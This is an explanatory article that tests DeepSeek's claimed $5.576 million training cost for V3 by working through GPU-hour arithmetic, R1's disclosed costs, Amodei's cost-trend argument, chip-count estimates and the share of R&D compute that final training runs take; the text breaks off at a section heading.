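# Did DeepSeek train a frontier model for $6 million?

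## What the $5.576 million figure counts

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou, China. It develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and lets anyone download and run them. On 26 December 2024 it released a model, V3, along with the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which put the training cost at $5.576 million. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models at the time. A month later the cost figure was in headlines around the world, usually rounded to $6 million, and people were arguing over whether to believe it.

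The $5.576 million figure covers the final training run, the one that produced the model DeepSeek released. It leaves out the experiments and failed attempts that came before. DeepSeek's defenders and critics largely accept this point, the final-run objection, but disagree about how much it matters.

### DeepSeek, High-Flyer and the two models

DeepSeek began as the deep-learning research branch of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade, according to WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI*. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had earlier co-founded the fund. Ma (2025) reported in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* that Liang started buying Nvidia chips by the thousand in 2021, two years before DeepSeek became a separate company. High-Flyer was still funding DeepSeek when V3 came out. DeepSeek had no outside investors until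 October 2026, when it raised nearly $16 billion in a single round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*. So the company that published the $5.576 million figure had started inside a fund that already owned chips in bulk.

V3 is a general-purpose model. DeepSeek trained it further to make R1, which it released on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a long chain of working before it answers.

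In pre-training, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict text. Ambuj Tewari of the University of Michigan, writing in Asia Times, gives the example of "The theory of relativity was discovered by Albert", which the model should continue with "Einstein". Each prediction leads to small adjustments in the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that make it up. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

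In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model produces answers and the training process rewards the good ones. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey whose current version covers R1, describes how DeepSeek first applied RL directly to the pre-trained V3, using fixed rules to check whether the answer matched the known one, whether the code ran, and whether the format was right. The resulting model reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore used a longer sequence for R1 itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists the steps: training on a few thousand example conversations, a round of RL, more training on selected answers, and a second round of RL.

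R1 was built on V3, so the two models share the same pre-training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, complained that public discussion of R1 kept confusing this pre-training with the later training that produced R1. That confusion explains much of the later misunderstanding of the figure.

### Chips, hours and arithmetic

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, called the active parameters, for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that much of the network consists of separate blocks, the "experts", and a router selects a few of them for each token. The amount of arithmetic in training depends far more on the number of active parameters than on the total, which is one reason such a large model could be cheap to train.

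Researchers count that arithmetic in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single operation such as a multiplication. Training runs of V3's size take trillions of trillions of them. DeepSeek counted its training in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Because GPU-hours measure chip time, the same number of FLOP takes more GPU-hours on slower chips or on chips that spend part of the hour idle until data arrives.

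The chips were Nvidia H800s. US export controls kept the H100, the standard model of the same generation, out of China, so Nvidia made versions that it could sell there, first the H800 and later the much weaker H20. According to a hardware analysis quoted in Nathan Lambert's *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, in the newsletter Interconnects, the H800 has the same computing power and memory bandwidth as the H100 but slower links between chips. Slower links are a handicap when thousands of chips must constantly exchange results, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own communication code to get around this limit.

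### The sum in the V3 report

DeepSeek's cost table has three stages and one price.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek wrote that each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its cluster of 2,048 H800s. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens took the 2,664,000 GPU-hours in the first row, or a little under two months. Context extension then trained the model to handle longer texts, first up to 32,000 tokens and then up to 128,000. Post-training covers the final work on V3's answers, including V3's own reinforcement learning.

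The $5.576 million is almost entirely the cost of one pre-training run, which accounts for $5.33 million, or about 96% of the total. Post-training accounts for $10,000.

The figure is also notional, not an amount anyone paid. DeepSeek measured the GPU-hours but assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Lambert points out that outsiders don't know whether DeepSeek owned or rented the chips (the report refers to "our cluster", which suggests ownership but doesn't settle it). Changing the assumed hourly rate by 50 cents changes the total by about $1.4 million. A test of the claim should therefore start from the 2.788 million GPU-hours DeepSeek reported using, and treat the dollar figure as a conversion.

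### What DeepSeek left out, and said so

Directly after the sum, DeepSeek wrote that it covers only V3's "official training" and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment tests one design choice by comparing a model trained with it to a model trained without it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes several, including tests of two of V3's new features on models of up to 228.7 billion parameters. Those were substantial training runs, and the table leaves out their chip time.

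How lopsided the ratio of trials to final runs can get is clear from Lambert's own work. For Tülu 3, an openly documented project at the research institute Ai2, the team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was happy with the recipe. One of them would appear in a table like DeepSeek's. (Fine-tuning runs are far smaller than pre-training runs, so the count of models says little about the money.)

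Research is the exclusion that DeepSeek named. A rental price for one run also fails to show several other things:

- Staff. Lambert counted 139 technical authors on the report.
- Data. Somebody had to collect and clean 14.8 trillion tokens, and human annotators checked some of the later training material. DeepSeek also trained V3 on output from an earlier model of the R1 series. The two families fed each other: an early R1 model helped to finish V3, and V3 then became the base of the R1 that the public got. The cost of that earlier model is not in V3's sum.
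- Failed runs. DeepSeek reported that the final run was very stable and that it never had to go back to an earlier checkpoint. That rules out hidden waste inside the run. It leaves open how many attempts came before.
- The purchase of a cluster. A rent does contain a slice of the chip's purchase price, and normally the electricity as well, so it would be double counting to add the whole cluster to the $5.576 million. But someone has to find the money up front. At $30,000 apiece, the market price Lambert uses for an H100, 2,048 chips would come to about $61 million, eleven times the headline figure, and SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, puts DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion.

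The table covers a narrow subject and DeepSeek labelled it as such, so it isn't dishonest. But even a careful reader could easily lose track of that limit. Lambert wrote that "the cited numbers are not yet true", and a note added to the post explained that this referred mostly to the public reaction, since DeepSeek had spelled out the exclusions.

### How the figure changed meaning

The first readings of the figure were close to the source. On the day of the release, the programmer Simon Willison concluded in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf* that it was now possible to train a "frontier-class model" for less than $6 million. He compared V3's training run with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which used about 11 times as many GPU-hours, according to Meta's published figures.

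By 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, news reports were applying the figure to R1, a different model. McKenna (2025), in *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*, wrote that, by DeepSeek's own account, R1 had taken two months and cost less than $6 million. BigDATAwire (2025) attributed to DeepSeek the claim that R1 had cost $5.6 million to train, and The Hill's *DeepSeek’s rise spooks investors, threatens to upend AI* (2025) applied the sum to the company's "latest models". DeepSeek's reports contained no such claim. The $5.576 million was for V3, and the company gave no price for R1's own stage of training until later in 2025, as The Decoder reported in *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. In money terms, this was the least harmful of the mistakes, because R1 was built on V3's pre-training and adding the cost of R1's own stage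 barely changes the total.

Replacing the verb "train" misrepresented the figure more seriously. A Reuters story, DealStreetAsia's *China's DeepSeek sows doubts on Big Tech's billion-dollar AI spending* (2025), used "build", and the Washington Examiner's *Chinese AI company DeepSeek has US spooked as powerful new competitor* (2025) used "developed". Developing a model includes research, trials and staff pay as well as the final training run, and DeepSeek had explicitly excluded the research and trials from its figure.

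McKenna compared the figure with the reported cost of creating OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and put it at 3% to 5% of that cost, a gap of 20 to 33 times. BigDATAwire compared it with the hundreds of millions that US companies spend to develop a model and cited a 50-fold reduction. The Washington Examiner compared it with the billions that OpenAI spent in 2024, which makes the gap at least several hundred times. DeepSeek's figure hardly changed across these comparisons, but the costs set against it widened from a single run to a model to a whole company's spending.

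Even the more modest comparisons are uncertain, because they rely on rough figures from two American executives. Sam Altman of OpenAI, asked whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, said it had cost more. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave $100 million as the typical training cost for models at the time. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* points out that neither explained what his number included. The numbers might cover only the final run's chip time, or they might also cover experiments and salaries. Without knowing which, nobody can say what fraction of either figure $5.576 million represents.

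Critics soon corrected the $6 million claim, though some of the corrections had problems of their own. The investor Gavin Baker, whom McKenna quotes, called the $6 million price for R1 wildly misleading and cited DeepSeek's list of exclusions, but he still treated the number as R1's. He argued that a lab can train a model of this quality with a $6 million run if it has already spent hundreds of millions on research and has access to much larger clusters. The condition is reasonable, but he gave no calculation for the "hundreds of millions". Two weeks later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told Bloomberg Television that the claim was "exaggerated and a little bit misleading" because DeepSeek seemed to have reported only the final training round, "a fraction of the total cost" (Fortune, 2025). That is a fair criticism of the headlines but an odd one of DeepSeek, which had published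 the same caveat in December.

Saying "it was only the final run" does not finish the job, however. It leaves the run itself unexamined, and it puts no size on the rest. A judge of the claim has four questions to work through:

1. Is the run plausible? Could 2,048 H800s have trained a model like V3 in under two months?
2. If so, was it unusually cheap next to the runs behind comparable American models, or about what one would expect by the end of 2024?
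3. What is missing from the $5.576 million, and how large is it?
4. What follows for the demand for AI chips, and for US export controls?

The order of the questions matters because there would be little point in debating whether the GPU-hours were a bargain if the reported number were false. In January 2025, many investors and commentators went straight to the fourth question without asking the first three about the figure they were using.

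## Checking the run and comparing it with US models

DeepSeek reported both the size of the V3 run and the chip time it took, so an outsider can check one against the other. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI did this in January 2025, when many people suspected DeepSeek of hiding the true cost. He concluded that the reported hours were plausible and, if anything, high for a model of this kind.

### Erdil's check of the V3 run

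The arithmetic in a pre-training run follows from a rule of thumb. For each token, a model performs about 2 FLOP per active parameter to make its prediction (one multiplication and one addition) and about 4 more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. That makes 6 FLOP per active parameter per token:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Erdil then calculated how much arithmetic the chips could have done in the reported time. He took the H800's peak speed as 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that DeepSeek used for much of the training. At that speed, 2,664,000 GPU-hours allow about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the run's utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieved, was about 23%.

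If DeepSeek had heavily understated its GPU-hours, the calculated utilisation would have been implausibly high. At 610,000 GPU-hours, for instance, the chips would have had to run at 100% of peak for the whole two months. Erdil called the actual utilisation unspectacular. That figure depends on his assumption that DeepSeek had the slower of two versions of the H800. The faster one has a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which would put utilisation near 17% and make the reported hours even easier to believe.

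Erdil was puzzled that the run had been so expensive, and his explanation was that the chips had to spend a great deal of time exchanging data. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over groups of 64 chips and sent each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers. Each time, 7,168 numbers, at two bytes each, have to be sent to another chip. Over 14.8 trillion tokens this adds up to about 10²⁰ bytes. If each of the 2,048 chips can receive 50 gigabytes a second over the network between servers, these transfers alone take more than 11 days. The results then have to be sent back, and the traffic roughly doubles because the same exchange happens again when the model's parameters are adjusted. Without countermeasures, communication could have taken longer than the 55 days of the actual run.

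DeepSeek's engineers hid part of this delay by having the chips calculate while data was in transit. They also arranged the training so that the experts handling each token tended to be close together, which moved much of the traffic onto the faster links inside each server. The run still reached only 23% utilization. Mixture-of-experts models reduce FLOP by more than they reduce chip-hours.

Some sceptics objected instead that V3 looked too good for 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and scores well below V3 on benchmarks. Erdil put the difference down to algorithmic progress, meaning designs that get more out of the same arithmetic. Llama 3 70B uses all of its parameters for every token, whereas V3's mixture-of-experts design uses only some of them, so V3 can be far larger without needing more arithmetic per token. V3 also has a newer form of attention,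 the mechanism by which a model uses earlier text. DeepSeek's own experiments with it on the previous model, V2, showed large gains, though Erdil was unsure how far to trust them. He suspected that DeepSeek also had better training data, but outsiders know much less about that.

### What outsiders can and cannot verify

Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters. Erdil calculated from the model's configuration file that the experts chosen by the router account for about 653 billion of them, which fits DeepSeek's total of 671 billion. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Amodei took the $6 million at face value but pointed out in a footnote that outsiders can verify the model's size but not the number of training tokens.

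Erdil's check could miss under-reporting, because both the token count and the GPU hours come from DeepSeek. If the company had really used twice as many of each as it reported, utilisation would still come out at 23%. Erdil replies that 14.8 trillion tokens is in line with other models of this scale, and that he saw no evidence of under-reporting. Even a run twice as long would have cost about $11 million at DeepSeek's price, which would be embarrassing for the company but would still make V3 a cheap model.

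### R1 as a test of the method

Erdil also estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million. DeepSeek released the real numbers eight months later, so R1 is a rare chance to check this kind of outside estimate.

In each step of R1's reinforcement learning, the model answered a batch of questions several times over. The training program scored the answers and adjusted the model towards those that beat the average for their question. The compute is therefore the number of steps, times the questions per step, times the answers per question, times the tokens per answer, times 37 billion active parameters, times 8 FLOP. (The factor is 8 and not 6 because V3's form of attention makes it about twice as expensive to generate text at these lengths.)

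Erdil estimated from charts in DeepSeek's original paper that the RL run took about 8,000 steps and that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens. The paper didn't give the number of questions per step or answers per question, so he used 1,024 and 64, respectively, from earlier DeepSeek work. He said this was the biggest source of uncertainty in his calculation. The result was about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or $1 million if the chips were as busy as in pre-training. A second round of RL might have doubled this, but Erdil left the total at $1 million because his guess at the batch size could just as easily have been too high.

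DeepSeek disclosed the cost in September 2025, in an updated version of the *DeepSeek-R1* paper that also appeared in *Nature*. The company used 512 H800s for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, the trial model that learned to reason through RL alone, and the same chips for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating training examples took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. Erdil's estimate was 3.4 times too high, which is fairly close given that he was missing an input, but his assumptions were off by much more.

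| | Erdil's estimate | DeepSeek's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers in total | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Utilisation | 23% (assumed) | about 1–2% (implied) |
| Cost of turning V3 into R1 | $1 million | $294,000 |

*The rows on questions, answers, steps and utilisation refer to R1-Zero.*

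Erdil had assumed about 100 times too many answers, but he also overestimated utilisation, which largely offset the error. If the answers averaged 4,000 tokens, R1-Zero needed only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the 101,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek spent on it imply a utilisation of little more than 1%. Answers grew longer late in the training, so the true share may be nearer 2%, still far below 23%. Erdil had considered very low values but rejected them because he calculated that RL would cost as much as pre-training if utilisation fell to around 5%, which he judged unrealistic.

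The share is probably so low because chips had to wait for the longest answers to finish. A model generates an answer one token at a time, and DeepSeek collected 8,192 answers, some up to 32,768 tokens long, before each round of adjustments. At 50 tokens a second, the speed at which DeepSeek served R1 to customers, the longest would take about 11 minutes, while chips that had finished shorter answers had little to do. Each round took about 18 minutes, based on DeepSeek's figures.

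Erdil had checked his estimate by pricing the same work at the rate DeepSeek charged customers for generated text, which gave $600,000 to $2.2 million. This seemed to confirm the estimate, but he had used the same inflated number of answers in both calculations, so the check could not reveal that error.

None of this weakens the check on V3 much, because Erdil had the GPU-hours and derived the utilisation from them. For R1, he had to assume a utilisation to estimate the hours. The 23% figure is for V3's pre-training, and applying it to a different kind of training can make an estimate wrong by a factor of ten or more.

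Some press accounts of the disclosure wrongly attributed the $294,000 to the 80 hours alone. Running 512 chips for 80 hours comes to $82,000. The $294,000 also covers R1-Zero and the training examples. Other accounts presented $294,000 as the full cost of R1 and left out V3, which brings the total to about $5.9 million.

The $294,000 figure for R1 also leaves out earlier experiments. DeepSeek wrote that it first experimented on a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, using A100s, an older generation of Nvidia chip, and that promising results gave it the confidence to scale up. It didn't report the hours those experiments used.

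### The same sum for V4-Pro

DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which came out in 2026, was the company's first new architecture since V3 and has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. R1 and the other models in between kept V3's design.

In the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek described the architecture and training in detail but, unlike in V3's report, gave no training cost, GPU-hours or cluster size. It did disclose that it had trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, which is enough for the rule of thumb:

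6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about three times V3's compute. At V3's utilisation and price of $2 per GPU-hour, pre-training V4-Pro would take 7.9 million H800 hours and cost roughly $16 million.

The $16 million is a rough guide to the scale of the run, and the real number may differ. Unlike V3's smooth run, V4's had what DeepSeek called "notable instability challenges", with sudden spikes in the model's error rate that forced the company to go back to earlier checkpoints. One of its remedies slowed training by about 20% whenever it was switched on, though DeepSeek used it only for short periods and called the overall slowdown negligible. The company may also have used other chips at other prices.

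The sum also leaves out more than it did for V3. Post-training accounted for $10,000 of V3's $5.576 million. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with its own round of RL, and then trained the final model to imitate more than ten of them. R1-Zero's training used its chips poorly, so this stage could be a substantial part of V4's cost.

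### Amodei's on-trend argument

Amodei argued that the V3 run, if real, was not unusually cheap, and that a model like V3 was to be expected by then at about this price.

The on-trend argument starts from the fact that training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year, as labs find better methods and chips improve. In 2020 Amodei's team put the gain from better algorithms alone at about 1.68x a year. By 2025 he guessed that the total gain, including hardware and engineering, was about 4x a year. The US models that V3 matched on DeepSeek's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were up to a year older, so on this trend an equally good model should have cost about a quarter as much. But Amodei judged V3 to be about 2x worse, meaning that a lab could have reached its quality for half the money even without any progress. Multiplying the 4x by the 2x gives 8x, so it would be normal for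 V3 to cost an eighth as much as the US models.

The argument also requires the cost of a US model, and Amodei gave only a rough figure, saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train". Eight times V3's $5.576 million is about $45 million. V3 beat the trend if Sonnet cost more than that, but if Sonnet cost less, V3 was on trend at best, which was Amodei's conclusion.

The threshold depends heavily on the yearly rate, and also on the time between the two runs, which was probably less than a year. Amodei dated Sonnet's training to 9–12 months before his essay and V3's to November and December, which puts them roughly 7 to 10 months apart.

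| Yearly fall in cost | Threshold with a 12-month gap | Threshold with a 9-month gap |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | $45 million | $32 million |
| 3x | $33 million | $25 million |
| 1.68x | $19 million | $16 million |

*Each threshold is the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at which V3 would be exactly on trend, if V3 is 2x worse.*

"A few $10M's" could reasonably mean $20 million to $50 million. At 4x a year and a 12-month gap, most of that range supports Amodei's claim. At 3x and nine months, most of it counts against the claim, and at 1.68x all of it does. The 1.68x rate is too low for this purpose because it ignores better hardware and comes from before the field sped up. But the choice between 3x and Amodei's guess of 4x is enough to change the answer.

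The 2x for quality matters just as much. Amodei called it generous to DeepSeek, saying Sonnet was far better at real-world coding and still ahead in many of Anthropic's own tests. Someone who trusted DeepSeek's benchmarks instead would drop the 2x, and the threshold at 4x a year would fall from $45 million to $22 million.

Amodei was not neutral, because he runs a company that competes with DeepSeek and was writing in defence of US chip export controls. He is one of the few people who know what Sonnet cost, but he declined to give the number, so nobody outside Anthropic can finish the calculation.

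Meta's published figures allow a comparison that doesn't depend on Anthropic and is more favorable to DeepSeek. Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before V3, took about 11 times as many GPU-hours, and a fall of 4x a year would explain less than a twofold difference over five months. But Llama uses every parameter for every token, which is an expensive design, so V3's lead over it is weak evidence of a lead over the most efficient US labs. Erdil's best guess was that DeepSeek still trailed OpenAI and Anthropic by around six months in software efficiency.

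Prices charged to users are even weaker evidence, because they include a profit margin. Amodei pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4, at about a tenth of the price and with better scores, a steeper drop than V3 achieved. R1 cost $2.20 per million tokens of output against $60 for OpenAI's o1, and Erdil thought that most of this difference came from OpenAI's large markup and DeepSeek's very thin one.

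DeepSeek's later models give some newer evidence on the rate. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a September 2026 model that has 16 billion active parameters when it generates text and was trained on 45 trillion tokens. The usual calculation puts its training compute at about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half of V4-Pro's. DeepSeek found the two models comparable in knowledge, reasoning and coding before post-training. Both came out in 2026, so the compute needed for that level more than halved in under a year. This fits a rate of 3x or 4x a year, or faster, but it is one pair of models from one company, graded on the company's own tests.

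Amodei seems right on his main point, that costs were falling fast enough to expect a model several times cheaper than Sonnet by the end of 2024. That trend can explain V3's reported cost without a secret breakthrough or a false report. His stronger claim, that V3 was on trend "at best and probably not even that", relies on guesses about how fast costs were falling and how much the two models differed in quality, as well as on Sonnet's undisclosed training cost.

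### How far DeepSeek trailed

Whatever the yearly rate at which training costs fall, a lab that reaches a given level some months after the leaders should pay less for it, so how impressive V3's price was depends on the size of the lag. Amodei described V3 as close to US models that were 7 to 10 months older. Erdil compared V3 with models from the leading labs and estimated a lag of six months, slightly below Amodei's range.

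DeepSeek reported a shorter lag in 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* says that V4-Pro trailed the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months" in reasoning. DeepSeek based this estimate on ranking V4-Pro ahead of the US models GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro and slightly behind their successors, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The gap with US models varies a lot by task. In DeepSeek's tests, V4-Pro had a higher rating than GPT-5.4 in competitive programming (3,206 against 3,168). It scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro on factual recall (57.9% against 75.6%) and lower than GPT-5.4 on longer tasks in a computer terminal (67.9% against 75.1%). A few months later, DeepSeek reported a similar pattern for V4.1-Flash, which matched leading closed models on standard tests of such work but fell behind on scientific tasks that call for expert knowledge. A lab's own benchmarks also tend to overstate how good its models are,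 as Erdil noted about R1, so 3 to 6 months is probably optimistic.

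## Estimating the costs left out

Outsiders have used two methods to estimate what the $5.576 million leaves out. Some count DeepSeek's chips and price the whole fleet, which gives hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Others look at how AI companies with known spending divide their chip time, which gives tens of millions. The second method is a better guide to what V3 cost, but the best-known estimate came from the first.

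### SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion

On 31 January 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips, of which about 10,000 were H800s and about 10,000 were H100s. The remaining 30,000 or so would be H20s, at least some of them still on order. SemiAnalysis estimated the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million, and it was confident that DeepSeek had invested more than $500 million in GPUs.

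The fleet of 50,000 GPUs is equivalent to only about 24,500 H100s, because 30,000 of them are H20s. An H20 has a peak speed of about 148 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, 15% of an H100's 989 trillion. The H20s therefore add 4,500 H100-equivalents, and the other 20,000 GPUs count as one each.

Readers can check very little of this. SemiAnalysis introduces the chip counts with "we believe" and refers readers to its Accelerator Model, a product it sells, for the detail. As support, it says that High-Flyer bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, that DeepSeek claimed in job adverts to have access to tens of thousands of GPUs, and that Nvidia had made over a million H20s in nine months. These facts make a large fleet possible, but nobody could derive the figure of 50,000 from them. The estimate still deserves some weight because SemiAnalysis tracks chip supply professionally.

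The dollar figures depend on the chip count, so they can't confirm it. Neither can Amodei's figure. In a January 2025 essay, he estimated that 50,000 Hopper chips cost around $1 billion, but noted that he couldn't be certain of the reported number of chips. The price is reasonable for such a fleet. At $30,000 apiece, the 20,000 H100s and H800s would cost $600 million, leaving about $13,000 for each of the 30,000 H20s.

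Even if SemiAnalysis was right about everything, its $1.6 billion figure overstates the cost of V3. SemiAnalysis itself says that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and that the two companies used them for trading, serving users, research and training. The servers also stayed in use after V3 was finished.

It is fairer to charge V3 only for its share of the chip time. If the servers last four years and the $944 million covers all four, SemiAnalysis's numbers give DeepSeek and High-Flyer about 860 million H100-equivalent hours for $2.54 billion, or just under $3 an hour. At that rate, V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours cost about $8 million. If the chips stand idle a third of the time, the cost rises to about $12 million, roughly twice DeepSeek's own figure for the run.

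SemiAnalysis compared the $6 million headline to treating one item on a bill of materials as the price of the whole product. That is fair, but $1.6 billion is too high a figure for V3, because it covers infrastructure that DeepSeek also uses for other work.

### Lambert's two estimates

Lambert's earlier article in Interconnects contains two estimates that are easy to confuse. One, for V3 itself, is that the pre-training experiments probably used 2–4 times the compute of the reported run, which is $11–22 million at DeepSeek's price.

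He based this on labs' usual practice of testing ideas in small runs, so that they spend little time on large runs that fail. Labs do thousands of these small runs, typically on models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and up to a trillion tokens. A run at the top of that range takes about one-eightieth of the arithmetic used to train V3. Lambert's estimate therefore equals 160 to 310 runs of that size, which is plausible for a lab testing several new features at once. The estimate leaves out side projects, such as the early R1 model that supplied some of V3's training data.

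The other estimate is for the whole company. Lambert put DeepSeek's yearly costs at closer to $500 million, including at least hundreds of millions for compute, though he admitted that he knew little about business costs in China. The compute figure looks high given his own evidence. He valued the GPUs at probably over $1 billion, at $30,000 per H100, which implies more than 33,000 H100s. But the chip counts he quotes in the same article range from 20,000 to 50,000 A100-equivalents. An A100 has a bit under a third of an H100's computing power, so even 50,000 A100s would equal only about 16,000 H100s.

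### How many chips DeepSeek had

The number 50,000 has been reported in several units. Lambert attributes a count of 50,000 A100-equivalents to Dylan Patel, who is also the first-named author of SemiAnalysis's article. Others spoke of 50,000 H100s, a reading that SemiAnalysis rejected. The largest version represents about three times as much computing power as the smallest.

Dozens of AI researchers and investors who met in China on 26 January 2025 to discuss DeepSeek gave a much lower count. In their summary, which appears in English in Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek*, they rejected the figure of 50,000, which they had heard from the head of the data company Scale AI. They wrote that public information pointed to around 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s.

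| Source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Geopolitechs, January 2025 | 10,000 A100s, perhaps 3,000 H800s | about 6,200 |
| Counts quoted in Interconnects | 20,000–50,000 A100-equivalents | about 6,300–16,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, January 2025 | about 50,000 Hopper chips | about 24,500, or 20,000 without the H20s |
| Leaked minutes, May 2026 | 20,000 "H-series" equivalents | about 20,000, if the unit is an H100 |

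*Conversions use peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.*

The low count is no better sourced than the high one. The participants argued that DeepSeek could not have many more chips because it cares about compliance and would not have broken US rules to buy them. That argument relies on DeepSeek's reputation. Still, their count is compatible with everything DeepSeek has disclosed. V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s fits within the 3,000 in their count, and DeepSeek ran its early experiments for R1 on A100s.

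In July 2026, a purported transcript of an investor meeting with Liang spread on the Chinese internet. The meeting was part of DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in May. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* reported from minutes of the meeting that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, most of which had arrived within the past two months.

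Zhang wrote that neither DeepSeek nor Liang had confirmed the minutes, and The Low Down, a newsletter that published a translation of part of the meeting, gave a similar warning. Bloomberg could not verify the posts either (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). Its sources said that DeepSeek suspended its second funding round partly because reports of Liang's comments had frustrated him. That suggests that some of the leak was real, but it is not evidence about the number of chips.

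If the minutes are accurate, SemiAnalysis's estimate was probably much too high. "Most" of 20,000 is more than 10,000, so in early 2026, before the new deliveries, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents. More than a year earlier, SemiAnalysis had estimated that it had 24,500. The low count of about 6,200 would have been closer.

Several things could explain the gap between the two counts. SemiAnalysis counted chips that High-Flyer shared, while Liang may have counted only DeepSeek's own. Some of the H20s on order may never have arrived. "H-series" is also vague and could include H20s. And Liang was asking investors for money to buy chips, which gave him a reason to stress how few he had. I put more weight on the lower counts for DeepSeek alone, but none of these sources is strong enough to settle the matter.

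### What AI companies spend on R&D compute

The cost of V3 depends on R&D compute and the share of it that goes to final training runs, not on the size of the fleet. R&D compute is all the chip time a company spends developing models.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final runs' share at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. Epoch AI, which Denain and Wu work with, had already produced the OpenAI figure. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that had to disclose their compute spending to list in Hong Kong in January 2026.

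| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Final training runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took the total from the listing documents and estimated the cost of the final runs. They included the models that each company released in a window starting one quarter later, because companies spend the money before they release the model. They estimated each model's training compute in FLOP, then converted it into GPU-hours and then dollars. Utilisation, which they put at 15–35% for pre-training, and the price of a GPU-hour, which they put at $1.50 to $3, were both uncertain, so they drew values for them at random 50,000 times to see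 how much the result varied.

Denain and Wu say the error bars on all three shares are wide. For example, a single video model, Hailuo 02, could have cost MiniMax between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. That understates the true share because the total still includes the research behind those models. Z.ai's share may be too high because its disclosed spending covers only compute bought from other companies, not its own hardware.

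The spending estimate behind OpenAI's figure is weaker. Epoch AI derived the $5 billion from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter was a projection. The reports put training at $3 billion and research at $1 billion, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. The cost of the largest final run, for GPT-4.5, is also uncertain. Epoch's low inputs (40,000 H100s for 90 days at $1.50 per GPU-hour) give about $130 million, and its high inputs (100,000 H100s for 165 days at $3) give about $1.2 billion.

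So the exact percentages are not very reliable. The broad result is more reliable, because three companies of very different sizes all spent most of their R&D compute on experiments, synthetic data (training text that models write) and models they never released, rather than on final training runs.

### Applying those shares to V3

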